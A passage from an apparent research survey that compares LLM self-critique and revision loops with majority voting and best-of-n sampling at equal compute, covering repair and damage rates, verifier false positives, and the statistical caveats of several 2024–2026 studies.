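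*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes rankers from verifiers. A ranker orders the candidates and returns the best, however bad it is, whereas a verifier accepts or rejects each candidate separately. With a verifier, sampling can stop at the first acceptance, or return nothing if every candidate fails. If the critique-and-revision loop may stop when a verifier accepts a draft, the fresh attempts should be able to stop early too. Otherwise they waste compute on questions that the first attempt has already solved.

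### When the selector makes mistakes

Most selectors are imperfect, and more samples cannot make up for all of their mistakes. Suppose a fresh attempt at a programming problem is right with probability $p$, and every right program passes the available tests. With probability $f$ the attempt is wrong but passes anyway, which makes it a false positive. A procedure that makes up to $k$ attempts and returns the first one to pass is right with probability

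$$A_k = \frac{p}{p+f}\left[1-(1-p-f)^k\right].$$

The bracketed term is the chance that at least one program passes, and it approaches 1 as $k$ grows. The fraction is the chance that a passing program is right, and it doesn't depend on $k$. With $p = 0.3$ and $f = 0.1$, seven attempts give about a 73% chance of a correct result, and more attempts can't raise it above 75%. With a perfect checker, seven attempts would give about 92%, and the chance would approach 100% with more attempts.

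Stroebl and colleagues measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short programming problems. They took the programs that passed the original tests and ran them against the much larger test sets in HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Weaker models had higher rates of false positives. For some of them, even an unlimited number of samples could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, which was correct more often than their passing programs were. Much of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests, so the ceiling depends on the checker as well as the model.

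In the formula, extra attempts never lower accuracy, but they can still do harm if returning a wrong program is worse than returning nothing. Suppose a right program earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4. A passing program in the example is then worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25 points on average, so it is best not to try at all. On a mixture of problems, the best number of attempts is often small but above zero, because the first few solve the easy problems and later ones mostly add passing programs for hard problems, where false positives are more likely. With this penalty of 4, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even when compute was treated as free.

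This ceiling may be higher or lower for a revision loop. A loop that stops when the tests pass can also return false positives, but a revised program that passes may be correct more or less often than a fresh one that passes. Stroebl and colleagues did not test refinement. An experiment on refinement would have to score the final programs with stricter tests than the ones used to select them, because otherwise every false positive would count as a success for either method.

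Even marking against an answer key can produce false positives, because a solution with faulty reasoning may end in the right number. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares automatic with manual marking and finds a gap that persists at different numbers of samples. False positives were more frequent on harder benchmarks, and in general models than in models specialised for mathematics. Pass@k measured with an answer key can therefore overstate how many problems a model solves with sound reasoning.

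If a question has few possible answers, luck alone can produce a high pass@k. Seven independent random guesses at a five-option question have a 79% chance ($1 - 0.8^7$) of including the right answer. If the answer is one of a thousand equally likely numbers, the chance is 0.7%.

On multiple-choice questions, pass@k may even be too weak a baseline for a revision loop that uses the answer key to decide when to stop. The loop continues only if the last answer was wrong, so a model that switches options each round benefits from the key. With five options, two random guesses that avoid every rejected option fix half of the wrong answers, while two that can repeat rejected options fix only 36%. A fairer baseline would also exclude rejected options, as the random guesser of Huang and colleagues does.

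### Temperature and tuning

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so seven fresh attempts are in principle identical, and a vote over them gains nothing. A critique-and-revision loop can still produce new answers at temperature 0 because each call has a different prompt. Huang and colleagues used temperature 1 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 0 for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) uses temperature 0 for its main runs, with up to two rounds of review. Temperature 0 is enough to test whether a review improves the first answer, but a resampling baseline needs a higher temperature.

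A higher temperature makes attempts more varied and usually makes each one less accurate. The best temperature for a vote may therefore differ from the best one for a single answer or a loop, and a baseline run at the loop's temperature may do worse than it could. The experimenter should tune each method's temperature on questions that are not in the final test.

Prompts, stopping rules and the number of rounds should also be chosen on separate questions from those used for the final comparison. *The Calibration Floor* splits the questions for each task into equal development and holdout halves before the model generates anything. Without such a split, picking the best-scoring option can create an apparent gain. The standard deviation of 0.91 points that Huang and colleagues measured on 1,319 questions corresponds to about 2.3 points on 200 questions. If an experimenter tries ten equally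 good critique prompts on the same 200 questions and reports the best, its score will on average be about 3.6 points too high. A baseline with one untuned prompt has no such upward bias, so the critique loop could appear to win by more than three points when the two methods are equally accurate.

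## When could a revision beat a fresh attempt in principle?

A rewrite can make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Let $p$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $r$ the repair rate (the share of wrong answers that revision makes right) and $d$ the damage rate (the share of right answers that revision makes wrong). After one revision, the right answers are the ones that survived plus the ones that revision repaired:

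$$p_1 = p(1-d) + (1-p)\,r.$$

Revision therefore improves on a single answer only if

$$r(1-p) > dp.$$

Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this is an accounting identity, not a model of how revision works. It holds on any set of questions if the same rule grades the answers before and after revision. Assumptions are needed only when someone uses rates from one set of questions to predict accuracy on another.

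The better the first answers are, the harder it is for revision to raise accuracy, because $r$ must exceed $d$ multiplied by $p/(1-p)$. That multiplier is 3 when 75% of the first answers are right and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a model that makes more than one in 19 of its right answers wrong loses accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both rates on open-weight models. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 89% right at first, then repaired 35.0% of its errors and spoiled 5.4% of its right answers. It needed to repair 45.6% of its errors to break even, so its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Olmo-3.1-32B repaired 20.7% of its errors on the same benchmark, but it spoiled 1.4% of its right answers and gained 1.7 points.

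Accuracy before and after revision is not enough to work out how often a model repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 review its answers to 200 GSM8K questions, the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183 after one round. Reitich calculates that the model may have repaired anywhere from none to all nine of its wrong answers, and so spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones.

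As with Gemma 4, some apparent repairs may only be formatting fixes. In Zhang's data, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right on 77% of single attempts in logs analysed by Bay and Yearick (2026) in *When More Sampling Hurts*. The low starting score probably has more to do with the prompt or how answers were read than with arithmetic. *The Calibration Floor* shows that such details can determine whether revision appears to help. Revision seemed to do harm when the prompts tended to cut answers short, because many rewrites contained no readable answer. The same models seemed to benefit from revision on the same tasks once the prompts were repaired.

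### Three calls, used in two ways

Three calls can produce an answer, a critique and a rewrite, or they can produce three fresh attempts. Suppose that $p = 0.60$, $r = 0.20$ and $d = 0.05$. Revision then gives

$$0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.20 = 65.0\%.$$

The accuracy of a vote depends on several further assumptions:

- All calls cost the same.
- A fresh attempt is as accurate as the loop's first answer.
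- Attempts at the same question are independent of one another.
- Each question has only two possible answers, so wrong attempts always agree.
- Every question is equally hard, with a 60% chance of a right answer on each attempt.

Under these assumptions, a majority vote over three attempts is right with probability $0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 64.8\%$, about the same as revision.

Revision does equally well here despite a low repair rate. A fresh attempt would be right on 60% of the questions that the first answer got wrong, three times the 20% repair rate. But it would also be wrong on 40% of the questions that the first answer got right, so replacing every first answer with a new one would leave accuracy at 60%. The revision loop raises accuracy because it leaves most right answers unchanged.

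If half the questions are easy, with a 95% chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 25% chance, average accuracy is still 60%. Revision still gives 65.0% if the overall repair and damage rates don't change. Voting raises accuracy to 99.3% on the easy half but lowers it to 15.6% on the hard half, for an average of 57.5%, which is worse than answering once.

| Procedure (three calls) | All questions at 60% | Half at 95%, half at 25% |
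|---|---|---|
| Answer, critique, rewrite | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Vote, two possible answers | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Vote, wrong attempts never agree | 74.4% | 64.6% |
| Best-of-3 with a perfect checker | 93.6% | 78.9% |

The third row allows more than two possible answers. If no two wrong attempts agree, two right attempts always win the vote, and one right attempt wins a third of the time if three-way ties are broken at random. With the same $p$, $r$ and $d$, revision can therefore score 7.5 points above a vote or 9.4 points below it. The repair and damage rates determine whether revision beats a single answer, but comparing it with voting also requires knowing how difficulty varies and how wrong answers are distributed.

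Keeping the repair rate at 20% is a generous assumption in the uneven case, because 94% of the wrong first answers are now on hard questions, and a model that usually fails those questions may be just as bad at repairing its answers to them. Revision would still beat the vote with a repair rate of just over 1%, but it would need 7.5% to beat a single answer, which uses a third of the compute. When voting lowers accuracy, a revision loop that beats the vote may therefore still be less accurate than a single answer.

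If the rates are the same on both halves, revision lowers accuracy on the easy questions from 95% to 91.3% and raises it on the hard ones from 25% to 38.8%. Revising only the hard ones would be better, if the model could identify them. Zhang trained classifiers to decide when to revise, using features of the first answer. The results were mixed, and he treats them as exploratory. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on a causal-reasoning benchmark, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective revision lost the entire gain.

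### A failed attempt is evidence of a hard question

Suppose a perfect checker stops the loop whenever an answer is right. The damage rate is then zero, and revision beats a fresh attempt if it is more likely to succeed after a failure. When all questions are equally hard, a fresh attempt succeeds 60% of the time. In the uneven example it succeeds only 29% of the time, because nearly all the failures are on hard questions, so revision can beat it with a lower repair rate.

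A critique and a rewrite take two calls, so at equal compute they should be compared with two fresh attempts. Two fresh attempts solve 84% of initial failures when all problems are equally difficult and 47% when difficulty varies. The assumed repair rate of 20% is well below both, which is why best-of-3 with a perfect checker is so far ahead in the table.

The chance that one fresh attempt rescues a failure has a simple form:

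$$P(\text{second right} \mid \text{first wrong}) = p(1-\rho), \qquad \rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\theta)}{p(1-p)}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the chance of success on a given question, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the correctness of two attempts at the same randomly chosen question. If all questions are equally hard, $\rho$ is 0. In the uneven example it is 0.51, which makes the rescue rate 0.60 × 0.49, or 29%.

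That amount of unevenness is realistic. Bay and Yearick estimated $\rho$ from the logs of *Large Language Monkeys*, which contain 10,000 attempts per problem, and found values between 0.41 and 0.61 for two Llama 3 models on GSM8K and MATH. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was right on 93% of its GSM8K attempts, and with their estimate, the formula predicts that a fresh attempt would succeed after about 55% of its failures. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right on 27% of its MATH attempts, and the predicted figure is only about 14%. Revision can therefore beat a fresh attempt most easily where the model is weak, provided that the model can still write a useful critique there.

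### More rounds

If the repair and damage rates stay the same from round to round, the formula for one revision can be applied repeatedly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the accuracy after $t$ rounds:

$$p_t = p_\infty - (1-r-d)^t\,(p_\infty - p), \qquad p_\infty = \frac{r}{r+d}.$$

In the example, $p_\infty$ is 80%. Two rounds of revision take five calls and give 68.8% accuracy, and three rounds take seven calls and give 71.6%. If there are two possible answers and all questions are equally difficult, voting is almost as accurate for the same number of calls, with 68.3% over five attempts and 71.0% over seven. Voting eventually does better because its accuracy approaches 100%, while revision levels off at 80%. In the uneven case, voting falls to 53.5% over seven attempts and approaches 50%.

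Yang and colleagues found that curves predicted from one round closely matched accuracy over five. But the predictions assume constant rates, which is a strong assumption when difficulty varies. If revision repairs the easier failures first, the repair rate falls as the harder ones remain, and a forecast from the first round will be too high.

### When the most common answer is wrong

As the number of attempts grows, a vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. Voting accuracy on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of questions whose most common answer is right, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling. Accuracy may not approach this ceiling steadily. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) describes mixtures of question difficulty for which accuracy changes direction infinitely many times as the number of votes grows.

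Bay and Yearick measured the ceiling in a log of 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at each problem in MATH500. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts, although at least one of the 256 attempts was right on 88% of problems. More than half of the attempts were right on only 20% of problems, so most of voting's successes came from problems where right answers were a minority but the wrong answers were spread over many different values. Examples with only two possible answers leave out this spread, so they make voting look worse than it often is.

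A method can also raise average accuracy while making a right answer less likely on most problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested a small Qwen model and a small Llama model on 198 hard science problems. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Gains of as much as 66 or 70 points on a few problems outweighed the more numerous losses.

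Repeated attempts share errors even though the model samples them independently. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions with the same model and found almost no correlation between attempts (0.0007) once the question was fixed. The shared errors come from the question, which makes the same mistake likely in each attempt. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that majority voting fails in situations that push every voter's accuracy below one half, no matter how many voters there are. More votes can't change which answer the model favours on such a question, but a critique could, because the model then answers a different prompt.

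### What a critique has to add

A new prompt helps only if it adds useful information to the question. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) argue that revision cannot reduce uncertainty about the right answer without outside information, because the same model wrote the draft from the same question. They had five models answer four-option mathematics questions and then reconsider. None improved significantly over generating an answer again, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got slightly but significantly worse.

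The experiment also included people, and their results count against a strict reading of the argument. Human annotators saw only the question and their earlier answer, as the models did, yet their average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so more thinking can reveal it without new information. Checking a draft can also take less work than solving the problem. For example, it takes one line to confirm that $x = 3$ solves $x^3 + x = 30$. When a draft is easier to check than to produce, a critique can add something that a fresh attempt lacks, provided that the model actually carries out the check.

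Accuracy can stay the same whether a model always keeps its first answer or ignores its draft and answers afresh, so unchanged accuracy doesn't show that revision amounts to resampling. In the uneven example, both models end at 60%, but the first has repair and damage rates of zero, while the second has a repair rate of 29% and a damage rate of 20%. Tao and colleagues found that models changed their answers more often than people did, and that helpful and harmful changes were about equally common. Their models, as a group, were therefore not always keeping their first answers.

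Models can also stay too close to the draft, as GPT-3.5 may have done when it kept most of its first answers on GSM8K. If the draft took a wrong approach, small edits will not fix it, but a fresh attempt might take a different one. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small code models with the same budget did better writing a new program without seeing the failed one than trying to repair it.

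### How many samples voting and best-of-n need

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, compare the number of samples that voting and best-of-n need to return the right answer. (The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, and its lead author is not the Huang of the GPT-3.5 experiments.) The result depends on a gap,

$$\Delta = p_{\text{right}} - p_{\text{second}},$$

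where $p_{\text{right}}$ is the chance that an attempt gives the right answer and $p_{\text{second}}$ is the chance of the second most likely answer. The right answer has to be the most likely one, so $\Delta$ is positive. Voting needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ samples and best-of-n on the order of $1/\Delta$.

With majority voting, the right answer leads its closest rival by $n\Delta$ votes on average after $n$ attempts, while chance moves the lead by about $\sqrt{n}$. The lead is safe once $n\Delta$ is well above $\sqrt{n}$, which requires $n$ to be well above $1/\Delta^2$. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimated that about $4/\Delta^2$ samples are enough to identify the most common answer with 95% confidence. Best-of-n with a perfect checker needs only one right attempt. Since $p_{\text{right}}$ is at least $\Delta$, the chance that all $n$ attempts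 fail is at most $(1-\Delta)^n$, and $3/\Delta$ attempts bring it below 5%.

These rates describe the worst case for each method, and a particular question can need far fewer attempts. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 52.5% and the only wrong answer has a probability of 47.5%, so the gap $\Delta$ is 0.05. For a 95% chance of success, voting needs about 1,080 attempts and a perfect checker needs five. Now suppose the right answer has a probability of 5% and no wrong answer occurs twice. The gap is practically the same, but voting needs 93 attempts and the checker needs 59.

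Neither result is about critique. Huang, Li and colleagues prove a different kind of result for self-correction. They show that a Transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) can use feedback from a verifier to simulate online learning over a pool of experts. Roughly, the network contains several ways of solving problems and uses the feedback on each answer to shift towards those that work for the question. A single architecture can therefore solve several types of task, even when the type isn't specified.

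Feedback helps here because it lets a model avoid repeating methods that have failed. If a model has ten methods and exactly one solves the problem, it needs at most ten attempts when it remembers which methods have failed. If it picks a method at random each time, it needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of success.

Real models break the assumptions behind all three results. The voting result requires the right answer to be the most likely one, which was false for 55% of the MATH500 problems in Bay and Yearick's log. The $1/\Delta$ rate requires a selector that recognises right answers, and false positives limit accuracy no matter how many samples are drawn. The self-correction theorem establishes what a Transformer can represent, but training may not produce one that uses feedback this way. The theorem also assumes a verifier, so it does not apply to intrinsic self-correction. Tao and colleagues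 gave models minimal feedback, telling them only which of their answers were wrong. Some models then recovered more right answers than random reshuffling would have, and others recovered fewer.

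## Do models that criticise their own reasoning beat majority voting at equal cost?

Whether revision beats a fresh attempt has to be tested by experiment, because it depends on how often revision fixes wrong answers, how often it spoils right ones, and how the model's errors are distributed. On mathematics and factual questions, where a program can count matching answers, majority voting won in most experiments at equal inference compute. Nearly all of these experiments used small or older models.

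### An early test with a shared budget

In 2024, Wang, Jain and colleagues compared voting with six other reasoning strategies. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three open models on questions from GSM8K, MATH, CommonSenseQA, HotpotQA and TheoremQA (university-level problems that require theorems). Every method had the same cap on calls and tokens.

Of the six strategies, Reflexion comes closest to a critique-and-revise loop. The model answers, writes a reflection on what may have gone wrong, and answers again. Reflexion consistently did worse than voting, and its accuracy often fell as it used more of its budget. Voting was clearly the best strategy on every dataset except HotpotQA.

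Reflexion's results depended heavily on what determined when it stopped. Wang, Jain and colleagues used GPT-4 on MATH to compare Reflexion with a version that voted over its own successive answers. Reflexion did much better than that version when an answer key determined when to stop, but worse when GPT-4 did.

GPT-4 was a poor judge of its own work because it approved most of its wrong answers. On GSM8K it accepted 99% of its right answers but rejected only 16% of its wrong ones. It rejected 3% of its wrong answers on HotpotQA and 46% on MATH, its best result. A loop that rewrites only the answers GPT-4 rejects could therefore fix at most 16% of its errors on GSM8K. In these tests GPT-4 answered only yes or no, but written reasoning hardly improved its judgement of GPT-3.5's answers. On 160 of those answers, half of them right, it judged 78.8% correctly without reasoning and 79.4% with it.

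Wang, Jain and colleagues found that weighting each vote by GPT-4's confidence in the answer beat an unweighted vote on GSM8K and MATH but did worse on the other three datasets.

Self-evaluation clearly helped on one task, the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. A strategy called Tree of Thoughts has the model propose partial solutions, rate them and continue from the best. GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 puzzles this way. When it instead made 100 ordinary attempts at each puzzle, at least one attempt was right for only 56% of the puzzles, so even a perfect checker choosing among those attempts would have done worse. Tree of Thoughts solved none when random ratings replaced GPT-4's. However, the strategy doesn't revise finished answers, and partial solutions to this puzzle are probably easier to judge than a page of algebra. With GPT-3.5, voting did considerably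 better than Tree of Thoughts.

Wang, Jain and colleagues drew 100 questions from each dataset and reported no error bars or significance tests. Mirzaei estimates from the variance in his own data that a 95% interval for the difference between two methods on 100 questions extends 3 to 8 points either way, so many of the individual gaps could be noise. Reflexion's repeated losses across models and datasets are better evidence than any single gap.

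### Seven methods at equal token cost

Mirzaei ran the comparison again in July 2026, this time with confidence intervals. He used the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH500. With the two smaller models he tested seven methods:

- a single greedy answer;
- a single answer that starts with a written plan;
- Self-Refine with three rounds of critique and rewriting;
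- Reflexion with up to three retries;
- a forced version of Reflexion that always retries three times;
- best-of-8, with the model choosing among its own answers;
- a debate between three copies of the model.

The largest model was tested only with the greedy answer, Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and best-of-8, so there were 36 comparisons in all. No method had access to the answer key. Mirzaei compared each method's accuracy with that of voting at the same number of generated tokens, which he read off the curve of accuracy against tokens.

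His confidence intervals come from a paired bootstrap. For each question, he subtracts the majority vote's result from the method's result at the same inference compute. He then draws 150 questions at random with replacement, averages their differences, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of those averages form the interval. Because both methods answer the same questions, drawing more easy ones tends to raise both scores by similar amounts and has little effect on the difference.

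With seven methods in a setting, one may well look unusual by chance. The Holm correction guards against this by ranking the p-values and requiring the smallest to be below 0.05/7 to count as significant, the next below 0.05/6, and so on until one fails. For example, Self-Refine with the smallest model on GSM8K has an interval that excludes zero, but its corrected p-value is 0.097, so the result is not significant.

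No method reliably beat voting in any of the 36 comparisons. Voting was reliably better in ten of them: three against Self-Refine, four against forced Reflexion and three against best-of-8.

| Model and benchmark | Greedy answer | Self-Refine | Vote, same tokens as Self-Refine | Self-Refine minus vote (95% interval) | Forced Reflexion minus vote at its own cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% | −6.3 (−11.5 to −1.2) | −5.0 |
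| 1.5B, MATH500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% | −6.3 (−11.8 to −0.8) | −9.0 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% | −4.7 (−8.5 to −1.3) | −5.3 |
| 3B, MATH500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% | −5.1 (−10.5 to +0.1) | −4.2 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% | −3.6 (−6.9 to −0.9) | −5.5 |
| 7B, MATH500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% | −6.3 (−11.1 to −2.0) | −10.1 |

A stricter correction across all 36 comparisons leaves only two significant. By their p-values, these must be best-of-8 with the 3B model and forced Reflexion with the 7B model, both on MATH500. No single Self-Refine result passes that test. Taken together, though, the Self-Refine results are hard to put down to chance. All six are negative, and the most favourable end of any of the six intervals is a gain of 0.1 points. (They are not six independent results, because the three models come from one family and answered the same questions.)

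Self-Refine scored exactly the same as the single greedy answer in five of the six settings, so it trailed voting in those five only by what voting gained over the greedy answer. With the 7B model on MATH500, Self-Refine used 2,627 tokens per question, enough for about five fresh attempts. Using those tokens for voting raised accuracy from 67.9% for one sampled answer to 73.0%. Three rounds of critique and rewriting left accuracy at 66.7%, the same as the greedy answer. Revision lowered the score only for the 3B model on MATH500, which got four fewer answers right out of 150.

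The loop probably changed few final answers, since repairs and damage would be unlikely to cancel out exactly in five of six settings. Mirzaei doesn't report repair or damage rates for the loop, but he released every generation, so anyone can count them.

The model might have found more errors with a better critique prompt. The prompt here asks it to review its solution, point out errors and "be specific and brief". Kamoi and colleagues had objected to negative results based on simple prompts like this one.

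Forced Reflexion was slightly less accurate than the greedy answer, getting 15 fewer questions right out of 900 across the six settings. Its prompt tells the model that the answer may be wrong and has it solve the problem again, which may lead it to replace right answers with wrong ones.

Mirzaei split the smallest model's MATH500 results by difficulty and found no sign that revision fares best on hard questions. In principle it should, because a fresh attempt at a hard question is likely to fail again. Self-Refine trailed voting by 3.2 points on the easiest problems, 9.4 on the middle level and 6.5 on the hardest. The groups contain only 30 to 82 problems, and he treats the split as exploratory.

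### When the model chooses instead of rewriting

Best-of-8 tests the model's judgement alone, because the model picks one of eight answers without rewriting any. As reported earlier, majority voting over the same eight answers clearly beat the model's choice at 1.5B parameters but not at 7B. The gap did not shrink steadily with model size, since at 3B it was 5.3 points on GSM8K and 17.3 on MATH500, the largest of all.

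The gap closed at 7 billion parameters mainly because the model chose the most common answer more often. On GSM8K, the smallest model chose a different answer from the most common one on 30 of the 150 questions, the middle model on 17 and the largest on 8. On MATH500, the numbers were 55, 48 and 24.

When the model's choice and the most common answer differed and one of them was right, it was usually the most common answer. The largest model's choice was right in 20% of these cases on GSM8K and 33% on MATH500, and it would need to be right in more than 50% to beat majority voting. Given the accuracy gaps, those percentages work out to only one of five questions on GSM8K and two of six on MATH500. Mirzaei sees no trend towards 50% and predicts that larger untrained judges will not beat majority voting, but his data can hardly test that.

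The smallest model picked the first of the eight solutions about three quarters of the time, so some of the poor choices had nothing to do with the mathematics.

At 7 billion parameters, a model does almost as well as majority voting when it chooses among solutions, but still does worse when it rewrites them. One likely reason is that a model choosing among eight fresh solutions gets most of the benefit of voting by agreeing with the majority. Rewriting provides no such majority, only a single sequence of solutions, each written with the previous one in view.

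As published, Reflexion relies on the model's judgement of a single answer, which is why the smallest model never retried. The 3B model retried on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH500 questions, and trailed voting by 1.4 and 1.5 points, too little to tell from zero. The smallest model's Reflexion had the best result relative to voting, 3.9 points above it on GSM8K, though this was also within the noise. It came out ahead because it used almost no compute on self-criticism, so the baseline it was compared with was about one sampled answer. Anyone who saw only the accuracy might have credited reflection with the result, so a study of a self-stopping loop needs to report how often the loop revised.

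### How secure the result is

The MATH500 results are less reliable than they look because each call was limited to 1,024 tokens, and many solutions were cut off before reaching a final answer. Methods that return a single solution lost 10% or more of their answers this way, while voting needs only some of its attempts to finish.

Mirzaei repeated the analysis using only the questions where every method and every sample had produced a readable answer. This left 109 MATH500 questions for the 7B model. Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 points to 4.5 and was no longer significant (p = 0.058). Best-of-8 with the model choosing the answer was now significantly better than voting at equal inference compute, by 2.7 points. The questions he removed were the longer and harder ones, so neither analysis is clearly the right one. On GSM8K every answer was readable, so the 7B model's 3.6-point Self-Refine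 deficit there is better supported than the MATH500 figure, though smaller.

The study also ran each method only once, so its intervals account for the choice of questions but not for variation between runs. Mirzaei says the methods he ran at temperature 0 repeat exactly, but his main table gives some reason to doubt this. The smallest model never retried under Reflexion, so its answers should have matched the greedy ones, but it got three more right on GSM8K and two fewer on MATH500. Either the runs differed, or the scoring program took the answer from a different piece of text. Until someone checks which happened, the exact ties between Self-Refine and the greedy answer should be recounted too.

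All the sampled attempts used a temperature of 0.7, which may have weakened majority voting. With the 3B model on MATH500, a single sampled attempt scored 5.7 points below the greedy answer, so a lower temperature might have raised the whole voting curve there.

The paper is a preprint by a single author, and its text doesn't always match its tables. Some passages still describe four settings, 28 comparisons and six significant losses, apparently because they were written before the 7B runs. The main table has the six settings, 36 comparisons and ten losses given above. Mirzaei discloses that his analysis at first scored best-of-8 as a plain vote, which completely hid best-of-8's deficit. He found the mistake by comparing two numbers that should have differed. He then wrote a second program to recompute the results, but his description of that check covers only four settings.

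### Models that already check their work

Developers train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, to write out their working at length before answering. As they do so, the models often flag a possible error, try another approach and check the result. A single fresh attempt by such a model may already include critique and revision, in which case a separate loop for them repeats work the model has already done.

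*Think Deep, Think Fast* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared voting with several other methods on reasoning models and ordinary ones. The test problems came from MATH500, the 2024 AIME competition (30 problems) and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In the paper's revision loop, the model criticises its latest solution, rewrites it and scores each version, and the scores help decide which version to return.

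For two reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, with 70 and 32 billion parameters, voting matched or beat revision, and none of the methods improved much on voting. Among non-reasoning models, voting beat most methods for Qwen2.5-72B, but revision beat voting on every task for Llama-3.3-70B.

The Llama result is the best evidence here for prompted critique, and it comes from a model ten times the size of the largest one Mirzaei tested, but it is still weak. Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran the revision methods only once because of their cost, and they warn that the curves may be volatile. A single AIME problem changes the score by 3.3 points. They also tried several rules for choosing the final answer, such as taking the last version or the highest-scoring one, which makes it more likely that one of the curves beats voting by luck. The paper does not define its unit of cost, so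 it is unclear whether the loop's cost includes rereading its drafts.

The critique prompt may have made revision perform worse. It describes the model's answer as weak and instructs the model to find every possible flaw, whether or not the answer is right. If a reasoning model is usually right the first time, this prompt could lead it to spoil more correct answers than it fixes wrong ones. Revision might have performed closer to majority voting with a neutral critique prompt.

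Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared reasoning models' repeated attempts at the same question and found that the wrong ones were usually longer and had more words that suggest self-checking, such as "wait", "however" and "alternatively". The self-checking may not have caused the errors, because a model that is stuck will also write more and express more doubt.

Training made a larger difference than any of these methods. Ordinary models with very large inference budgets still scored well below reasoning models, and Llama-3.3-70B struggled to match the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. That training changed much more than how often the model checks its work, so the gap does not measure the value of self-criticism.

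None of these studies tested a frontier model from 2026. Larger models may write better critiques, but their first attempts may also contain fewer errors to find. GSM8K would be of little use for testing this, since the 7B Qwen model already reached 93.4% on it with 16 votes.

### Two studies that report large gains

Two studies from 2025 give a much more favourable picture of self-correction. Neither compares it with voting in its main results.

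In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Butler, Kozodoi and colleagues (2025) report that self-reflection improved mathematical accuracy by up to 220%. They tested ten models on 100 questions from MATH500, asking each model to review its answer once or three times. The 220% gain was for Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, which went from 22% to 71% after one reflection. In a separate analysis in the same paper, its accuracy rose from 30% to 64%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 74% to 86% after one reflection and 88% after three.

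The baseline was a single answer without reflection, and its prompt lacked the reflection prompt's instruction to think "step by step". Nova Micro may have gained so much because it worked the problem out in writing only the second time. Huang and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between prompts in Self-Refine's word-inclusion task.

Other results in the paper fit this explanation. Nova Micro gained only one more point from two further reflections, as expected if the first reflection had supplied a missing instruction. In a database-query task where the first prompt did ask for reasoning, reflection changed accuracy by only a few per cent and made several models worse. A direct test would be to add the step-by-step instruction to the first mathematics prompt and measure how much of the gain remained.

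Butler and colleagues also compared reflection with a longer single attempt, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet's built-in reasoning. With a budget of 4,096 thinking tokens, the model scored 93%, more than it did after three reflections. With 1,024 tokens, it scored lower than it did with one reflection in the same time. Reflection could therefore compete with a short built-in reasoning budget, but the study does not show how either compares with several fresh attempts, because it leaves parallel sampling and voting to future work.

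Their significance tests add little evidence. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the answers and ran t-tests as if the 100 resulting accuracies were separate observations. Drawing more bootstrap samples would make almost any difference significant without adding any new questions. By this method, 470 of 496 pairs of configurations differed significantly on only 100 questions.

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, built the CorrectBench benchmark to test 11 self-correction methods on seven datasets, using about 100 questions from each. They compared the methods with a plain prompt and with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised accuracy on MATH from 75.1% to 81.8%, compared with 72.6% for step-by-step reasoning. On GSM8K, a single answer with step-by-step reasoning did about as well as Self-Refine (92.0% and 91.7%).

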